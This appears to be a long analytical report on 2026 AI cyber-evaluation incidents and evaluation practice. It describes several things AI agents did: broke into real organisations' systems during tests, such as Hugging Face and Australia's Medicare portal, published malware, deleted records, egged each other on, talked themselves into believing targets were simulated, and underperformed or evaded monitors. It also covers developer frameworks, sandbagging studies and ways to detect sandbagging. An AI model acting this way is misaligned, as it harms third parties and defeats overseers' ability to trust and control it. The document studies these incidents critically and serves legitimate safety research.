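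According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of these were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. METR's explanation fits better with the fact that most agents already had the right answer. They thought the program would also check how they had obtained it,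 but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but continued when a fellow agent posted "GO". A developer that tests one agent at a time would not see this kind of influence.

OpenAI also missed early signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several such warnings that the company did not act on. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It had that technology in July but did not run it on these tests.

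Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. For those few days, investigators had no suspect for a sophisticated attack, and people might easily blame a foreign government in such a situation.

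### One contractor, four developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. The tests used an environment from Irregular, which later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

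Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic was able to contact two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

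Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of its test records afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so occasional checks would almost certainly have missed the problem.

The full review did not include one set of records from tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those records, which took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other incident as serious as these.

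Other developers had used the same contractor. Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, reported in August that a Meta model had exploited another organisation's security flaw during a test. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google said the model stopped in all three cases. It made sure the three companies knew, but did not announce the breaches until the *Wall Street Journal* uncovered them in September. Google's reason, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, was that the models had done the companies no damage.

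Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular regards the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue and told all four developers in late July. The attack on Hugging Face was separate, since it started in OpenAI's own systems. Irregular's description of the technical cause is fair, but one fault at one contractor looked to the public like a series of unrelated accidents because each developer decided for itself when to disclose it.

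| Developer | Test environment | Time of the incident | Public disclosure | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (first three incidents) | Irregular | From April 2026 | 30 July | Three organisations breached, data taken |
| Google | Irregular | May 2026 | September | Three companies breached, no damage according to Google |
| OpenAI | Its own | July 2026 | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Servers breached, some private data taken |
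| Anthropic (Mythos 5) | UK AISI | – | 4 August | No harm identified |

The last row concerns a test in which UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access. The public AI Incident Database attributes 17 unauthorised events to Mythos 5. Many were reportedly attempts to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. UK AISI detected and contained the activity.

### Whether the models knew

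In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models. Claude had written in its reasoning that the systems were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a later assessment. It now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. The assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July account did not mention.

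The later view rests on better evidence. Anthropic restarted the models from points within the original runs and changed what they could see. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that someone might get hurt but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence of this was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often after Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had stopped in the original run carried on in most of the repeat runs, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

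Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret, and Anthropic is cautious about it. Anthropic had no warning of behaviour this serious from its tests before release, partly because it had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed real and simulated features and had no permitted solution.

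### A government portal in Australia

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, but the Australian government believes the agent saw no personal data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

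The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, so this was not misuse by a customer. It is less certain whether the breach happened during a test. OpenAI found it in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it could have happened during either evaluation or training. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) describes the review as one of models in training, and OpenAI responded by adding precautions to its training environments. The breach therefore probably happened during training, though the published accounts don't confirm this. If it did, rules that applied only to safety tests would not have covered it.

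OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but told Australia only on 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. It wrote to a general address for security tips, where staff noticed the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard a week after that. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, before the government knew of the breach.

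The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident unacceptable and told Altman of his "extreme concern". By then Australia had learned of at least four cases in which OpenAI's agents had accessed its government sites. In October an OpenAI executive admitted to a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. He said new real-time monitoring had since allowed the company to report another intrusion, into a New South Wales crime research database, within 48 hours.

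In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It plans to set up a regulator that can evaluate models and punish companies, and will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing such harm. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that developers will have to report misbehaving models and cyber incidents immediately. Developers now decide for themselves whether to disclose these. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

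HeadTopics also says that the agent broke no current law. The federal police said, more narrowly, that they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Australia is a close ally of the United States, and OpenAI eventually admitted what its agent had done, so the dispute stayed between a government and a company. If the agent had instead entered a ministry's network in a country hostile to the United States, and that country had discovered it in June, investigators would have traced the intrusion to an American company and found nobody who could explain it, because OpenAI did not yet know. A claim in August that the agent had acted on its own might have sounded like an excuse.

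### How testing changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. The internal ones resumed fairly soon, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that external ones had restarted too. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
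- Testers first have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision.
- They confirm that each task is solvable.
- The instructions specify which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside those limits.

The rule about solvable tasks addresses a cause shared by several incidents, since both Claude and OpenAI's agents looked elsewhere when they were stuck. It is also the hardest rule to follow. UK AISI deliberately planted no route in its "Zero Energy" range, so the designers could not have known in advance that a model would find one. The rule on internet access has a drawback too, because a sealed network is less like the real one an attacker would face. Where a test does need the internet, Anthropic says it will work out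 with the testers whether they can reliably stop a model that exceeds its limits.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing that involves tools. If there is a severe alert, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Testing without safeguards is still necessary to measure what models can do, but it means running them when they are most dangerous.

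Monitoring a model's reasoning is also imperfect. When Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the old incidents, they missed the worst one because Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated misled them too. The live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

At the end of August, Anthropic was still keeping some high-risk training environments closed until staff could review them, and on 26 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. Outside cyber testing had resumed by December, since UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on "Zero Energy". METR had also agreed with Anthropic to investigate the company's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The findings do not appear to have been published yet. METR's November report on Anthropic covered a separate subject, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic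 using AI to speed up its own development?*

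## How these tests relate to evaluations for other harms

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no criminal involved, using the same hacking skill that a criminal would want from an AI model. A cyber test therefore gives evidence about at least two dangers: people who misuse a model and agents that exceed their instructions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes account of both. A model reaches the "High" cyber level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. Criminals could use such a model to attack more often and on a larger scale. If the model can also work for long periods without direction, it might get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. OpenAI therefore requires protection against malicious users before it releases such a model, and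 protection against the model itself before it uses the model widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. This makes sense, because knowledge of biological viruses would not help a model escape from a test environment.

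With GPT-6 Astra, evidence about what outsiders could do with the model changed how OpenAI's own researchers were allowed to work. After early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" cyber level, OpenAI applied its strictest isolation rules to all work with the model and began monitoring every use of it that involved tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

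But the two dangers call for different tests. To study misuse, testers remove the safeguards and push the model as hard as an attacker would. To study an agent that exceeds its instructions, they also need to know how often it tries to do so with the instructions and software it will have in actual use. The two kinds of test can give very different results, as OpenAI found when it ran its models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal set-up.

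General measures of autonomous work are relevant to even more risks. METR, for example, estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. A model that can work alone for days could run a cyberattack for a criminal, follow a plan nobody approved, or do AI research. Persuasion also matters here, because OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy includes the ability to trick people when an attack requires it.

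### The most a model can do and what it usually does

Tests for bias, child safety and privacy mostly measure what a model does in ordinary use. Testers run the finished product with its safeguards on, give it requests like those of real users, and count how often it stereotypes people, gives a child unsuitable material or reveals personal details. A refusal may be the right result in a child safety test even if it would invalidate a weapons test.

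The same failure rate can have very different implications in the two kinds of test. If a model that screens job applications treats 2% of women unfairly, that is 20,000 people in every million, however good the model's best work is. If a model solves a dangerous technical problem in 2% of attempts, its average score is low, but someone who tries 200 times has a 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%, chance of at least one solution, if the attempts are independent. That person must also be able to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer exploit and hard for a laboratory protocol.

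A good result in one kind of test is therefore only weak evidence of a good result in the other. A polite, unbiased chatbot may be able to help someone attack a power station, and a model that isn't capable enough to help any attacker may still produce discriminatory answers.

### Which risks the frameworks cover

The table compares three developers' frameworks with the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary 2025 code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The frameworks are OpenAI's from April 2025, the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

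| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Biological and chemical tracked, nuclear and radiological under research | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber | Tracked | Tested in practice | Yes | Yes |
| Political influence | Dropped in April 2025 | Covered by rules for users | Yes, as "harmful manipulation" | Yes, as "harmful manipulation" |
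| Loss of control | Related abilities under research | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Lower-level threshold for stealth and awareness of its situation | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Yes | As part of loss of control |
| Advice in interstate crises | No | None apparent | No | Not a named risk |

It is unclear whether Anthropic's policy sets a separate threshold for cyberattacks or political influence. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, but does not seem to have published a new version by early November.

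A developer can also list a harm in its safety documents but do little testing for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document it has to comply with the Code and a Californian law, includes election interference and influence operations. It has three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for CBRN and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for handling the most serious risks.

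Boulanin and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that all twelve safety frameworks they listed rank misuse as a priority, "whether for influence operations, cyberattacks or weapon development". This is true of the three frameworks in the table if it means that each prioritises some kind of misuse, but it is wrong if it means that every framework prioritises influence operations. OpenAI had removed persuasion seven months earlier, in the version they list. They also date Google's framework to 2024, but Google added manipulation only in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

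When asked what should be the international community's primary concern, the experts chose political misuse ten times, cyberattacks six times and physical attacks five times. The frameworks, however, cover biological and chemical weapons most consistently.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023. OpenAI removed it in the second version, dated 15 April 2025. The company now tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where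 a picture came from. It still forbids using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations.

The definition of severe harm is a bigger obstacle than measurability, since persuasion is easier to measure in people than help with weapons. A foreign government that swings an election may kill nobody and destroy nothing, so a count of deaths and dollars can miss serious damage to a country's politics. OpenAI's second framework has a much lower bar, with risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident as examples, but it uses the same two units.

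OpenAI's case for monitoring is stronger, because a test before release can't measure how many people a campaign will reach. A company that monitors its users may notice thousands of fake accounts. But it can monitor only its own service, and a propagandist can switch to a downloadable model. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in favoring monitoring, since it would then not have to run a test before every release.

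A Google representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations of manipulation, including some with human participants. At the time, Google defined the risk as misuse of a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts".

### Risks that no single model contains

Tests like these can't find structural risks, because such risks depend on how governments, companies and the public respond to AI. A model that can greatly speed up weapons research would get the same score whether one state has it or all its rivals do too. But if only one state has it, its rivals may fear falling behind, while if they all have it, the balance between them may barely change, though every arsenal becomes more dangerous.

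The course of an arms race can depend more on how frightened governments are of each other than on a new AI model, and no test of the model could reveal that fear. In the 1930s the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with equations in which each side responds to the other's weapons. In a simple version, each of two governments spends 10 billion a year plus *r* times what its rival spends, where *r* represents how frightened they are of each other. Spending settles at 10/(1 − *r*) billion each, which is 20 billion if *r* is 0.5 and 100 billion if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, spending never settles. If a new AI model led both governments to raise the fixed amount from 10 to 11 billion, spending would rise by a tenth, to 22 or 110 billion. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 would multiply spending by five.

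Boulanin and colleagues explain that publishing a model's files could strengthen armies and malicious groups, while withholding them could lead states that feel inferior to respond in other disruptive ways. China has already responded this way to US restrictions on its access to AI chips, with measures that included a UN resolution criticising export controls.

A capability test can still give early warning of one cause of international instability. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research so fully that it could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, for example in energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only the automation of AI research. A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would also meet the threshold,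 if automation was probably the cause. Doubling here means two years' progress in one, so a usual yearly gain of ninefold would become 81-fold. This second condition concerns a trend across several generations of models, so testing one model could not establish it.

Other methods would have to study the states themselves. Officials from several countries could play through a scenario in which a rival suddenly gains such a model. Economists could track how fast firms adopt AI and who loses work, and arms control researchers could follow military contracts and chip exports. These methods are much less precise than a benchmark, and how thirty officials act in an exercise is weak evidence of what thirty others would do.

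Boulanin and colleagues believe that responsible innovation can prevent or reduce most of the risks, including structural ones. That seems optimistic for arms competition. A company may foresee that its product will alarm a rival state but be unable to prevent that alarm, because a competitor is about to release something similar. Anthropic similarly argues that a developer who pauses alone may let those with the weakest protections set the pace. The problem is real, but the argument also suits a company that wants to continue.

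### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness was the main limitation of UK AISI's study of Astra, and it threatens the validity of almost every test described so far. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI defines sandbagging as responding to an evaluation in a way that differs significantly from how the model would perform under real conditions.

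Test results can be badly misleading even if an agent only sometimes recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 10% of runs it believes are real and in 1% of runs it believes are tests. If it recognizes the test 80% of the time, testers will observe harm in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of runs, less than a third of the true rate.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave models 1,000 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Much more capable models have come out since.

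By early 2026 this had become a practical obstacle. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a preliminary examination by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found no serious misalignment, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Later that year, the same problem made it hard to interpret the newer models' results in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident.

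Models can also underperform deliberately, at least in contrived conditions. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024), models read in a document that if they scored well in arithmetic, the developers would remove that ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can, when instructed, do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and normally on others. Neither experiment shows that a released model has concealed knowledge of weapons from its testers unprompted, but a developer who wanted to avoid costly safeguards could instruct or train a model to conceal it.

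Testers have several ways to look for these problems:

- They read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. This gives a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing so.
- They repeat a run with more or fewer clues that it is a test and compare the behaviour, as Anthropic did after its incidents.
- They examine or alter the model's internal activity. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed activity linked to recognising tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.
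- They train the model briefly on correct answers. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably knew the subject already.
- They add small random changes to the model's internal numbers. This normally lowers scores, but Tice and colleagues found in 2024 that it can raise the score of a model that is holding back.

Simple statistics can catch clumsy attempts to underperform on purpose. On WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, guessing would give about 102 correct answers, and rarely fewer than 85. A model that got only 60 right would almost certainly be avoiding the correct answers, unless the answer key was faulty. But a model that held its score down to about 102, or to the score of last year's model, would pass this check.

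If OpenAI can't measure a model's true performance, it plans to assume a cautious upper estimate. For example, it could treat a model that does as well as experts in most of biology but poorly in virology as an expert virologist. The developer would then pay for safeguards it might not need. OpenAI also expects the problem to grow. In its lowest tier for loss of control, a model may underperform when someone instructs it to, while a model in the middle tier can reliably escape detection by many methods, including monitoring of its reasoning. Anthropic likewise says it can't guarantee it will keep meeting its own standard for misaligned AI, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

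### Which harms to test first

People who put catastrophic misuse first argue that some harms, such as a pandemic, can't be reversed, whereas a company can repair a biased model after complaints. If a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, more than most everyday chatbot failures could cause.

Their critics reply that the 1,000 is a guess. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 100, and no one can tell from current evidence which figure is closer. But bias, exploitation and disinformation are already hurting people. The critics also think money has distorted the choice. Boulanin and colleagues cite an estimate that philanthropists gave $110–130 million in 2024 to work on existential risks from advanced AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research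 Institute, has argued that such funders promote a dangerous idea of AI safety.

According to Boulanin and colleagues, experts from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) often give priority to inequality and social and environmental damage. Much of the lithium and cobalt for AI hardware comes from these countries, and many of the poorly paid workers who label training data, which sometimes includes violent material, live there. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that Western companies were bringing in systems poorly suited to African needs while gaining control over the continent's digital infrastructure. Evaluating a model's abilities before deployment would not detect any of these problems.

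These concerns also bear on peace and security. Disputes over minerals and water can contribute to conflict. In 2018 UN investigators found that people spreading hatred in Myanmar had used Facebook effectively. Facebook had few moderators who could read Burmese, and its neglect of everyday service in that language contributed to mass violence. Views within the Global South also differ. Samuel Segun, who works on AI governance in Africa, wrote for UNODA in 2025 about the global security risks of open-source models.

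Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has said that developers can and must address known and speculative risks in parallel, and Boulanin and colleagues agree. This is easy with automated tests, since developers can run both a bias benchmark and a virology benchmark. It is harder with laboratory trials and expert red-teaming, which draw on the same limited money and staff, so an organisation that can afford only one large trial has to choose which risk to test.

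The dispute has also become less clear-cut because cyberattacks by AI agents, which were speculative a few years ago, are now a present danger. Some tests also address both sides' concerns. Researchers have found that people can get around a model's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A developer that tested its refusals as thoroughly in Zulu as in English would serve Zulu speakers better and would also close a loophole that any attacker with a translation program could use.

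## Developers as testers of their own models

The company that built a model usually chooses which tests to run on it. It also decides how hard to push the model, which results count as dangerous, how much to publish and whether to release the model. It has an interest in the outcome, but some of this work is very hard for anyone else to do.

### What only a developer can do

A developer has its model long before anyone else does. It can test half-trained versions, read the training records and build a version that refuses no requests. In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests led OpenAI to suspect that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber danger. The model was still four weeks from release, so the company could change how its staff trained, stored and used it. Outside testers normally get access later and see less. METR (2026) had ten business days to test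 the abilities of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that September, and had access to the model only through its programming interface.

Developers also have engineers who can build a new test when an old one stops working. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark on turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had contained the answers, so it made a private version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had known about.

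A developer's main advantage as a tester is that it can fix the weaknesses it finds. OpenAI changed its training methods after Sol, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. An outside tester can report such a weakness but has to wait for the company to fix it.

### Pressure on the result

A worrying test result can delay a developer's release by weeks while its rivals release their own models. The developer could get a more reassuring result without lying. Suppose it can choose between five equally defensible versions of a test, each with an independent standard error of 5 percentage points. If the model's true score is 60%, the lowest of the five results will be about 54% on average. A developer that published only that result would be reporting a real measurement but understating the danger. No public evidence shows that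 a leading developer has done this, but outsiders would rarely be able to tell. The bias could also favor higher scores, because an alarming cyber score makes a product look powerful.

A company has more discretion in assessing its model once its tests become too easy. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique posted on an online forum, describes how this happened with Claude Opus 4.6. On one test of AI research skill, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. According to the critique, Anthropic's decision about the model's autonomy then rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. Employees are probably the best judges of whether a model can do their jobs, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

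Developers also have some control over what outsiders publish. METR drafted the summary of its work on Opus 5.5, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, but Anthropic cited the work as consistent with its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Both statements are accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take the second to mean that METR had audited the decision.

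A developer's tests can also rank models in the opposite order from an outsider's. OpenAI gave its models the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Later in September, UK AISI published a study in which Astra attacked out-of-scope software more often than Sol did. The two tests posed different temptations, so neither result disproves the other. But OpenAI had designed its test after the Hugging Face attack, when it was also training its models not to repeat that behaviour. A company naturally checks for the fault it has just fixed, while an outsider is more likely to look elsewhere. On 9 September, before UK AISI published its study, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests did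 not establish reliability in other settings.

Developers publish some results that make them look bad. The same system card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better, and when testers told it to underperform on evaluations, it could do so undetected. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in its comparison. These admissions are a reason to think that the companies' safety staff are trying to be honest, but they can't show whether the companies withheld less convenient findings.

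### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places a model at the "Critical" cyber level if it has either of two capabilities. The first is finding flaws that the software's makers don't know about in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and building working attacks of every severity on them, without human help. The second is devising and carrying out new kinds of complete attacks on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

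On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, although it had not yet shown that the model was that dangerous. This is a sensible way to treat doubt, because a company that waited for proof might leave the model on poorly protected computers for weeks.

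By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to name Astra its first Critical model. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of the protected part of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

Even these concrete results left the threshold open to interpretation. OpenAI described one browser and one operating system, and the framework does not specify how many systems count as "many". Astra also failed all of Irregular's hardest challenges. A company looking for a reason to stay below the threshold could probably have found one there, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

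The decision to release required a second judgement, which outsiders have much less evidence to assess. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gave no numerical threshold for what is sufficient. In OpenAI's test, Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve of the disguised requests. The finished product has other protections, including classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts, so its failure rate should be lower. How much lower depends on whether an attack that gets past one protection also tends to get past the others.

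OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The ordinary version could review code for weaknesses but blocked requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to approved defenders through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI had announced the model's Critical rating only two days earlier, in the same statement that expressed confidence in the safeguards, which left outsiders almost no time to dispute either before the release.

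### Opus 5.5, above one threshold and below the next

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (an undergraduate science degree, for example) to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which could be worse than anything in history and would normally require very rare expertise.

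Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold, although Anthropic (2026) admits that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model has. Because Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that the company had treated as passing out of caution, it gave Opus 5.5 the same status and added filters that block dangerous answers as they appear. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained so little from AI that Anthropic may well be overestimating how much its models help. If so, some users will have questions refused unnecessarily, which is a minor harm compared with the risk of an underestimate.

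For CB-2 Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion. Expert red-teamers found that Opus 5.5 had trouble producing new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made mistakes that non-specialists did not notice. Anthropic decided that a model with these faults can't replace scarce human experts. The last fault is perhaps the strongest support for that decision, because a team would turn to the model for expertise it lacked and so would have nobody to catch the errors. But a model can speed up a team of experts considerably without replacing any of them.

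Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The threshold had described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of company policies. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 described the change in late May. In June, the card for Mythos 5 stated that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", according to an online copy, *Claude Fable 5*. Under the old wording, it would have been much harder to place such a model below CB-2. The new wording may describe the intended danger better, and nothing public shows that Anthropic chose it for convenience. Still, Anthropic rewrote a test it had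 to pass itself, shortly before applying it to Mythos 5, the hardest case.

Anthropic called the June decision much less clear than earlier ones, and later decisions depend on it. It found that Mythos 5.1 was modestly better than Mythos 5 on automated tests, and that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Such comparisons greatly reduce the testing needed, but they place Opus 5.5 below the threshold only if Mythos 5 was far enough below it to leave room for two modest gains, or if the remaining weaknesses are as disabling as Anthropic thinks. MCNAIR's review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that Anthropic had last introduced a new automated test for CB-2 in May.

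Anthropic did take some account of the doubt by giving Opus 5.5 broader biology filters than CB-1 alone would require. These filters restrict research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The less capable Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower ones. In practice there is a level between the two thresholds, and Anthropic decides which models belong there. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards on his blog, questioned one such decision in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, so he asked why Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, needed the broader filters if Opus 5 could do without them.

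The broader filters also stopped many harmless conversations. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. To tell whether safety suffered, one would also need to know how many of the newly allowed requests were dangerous.

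### How much help is significant

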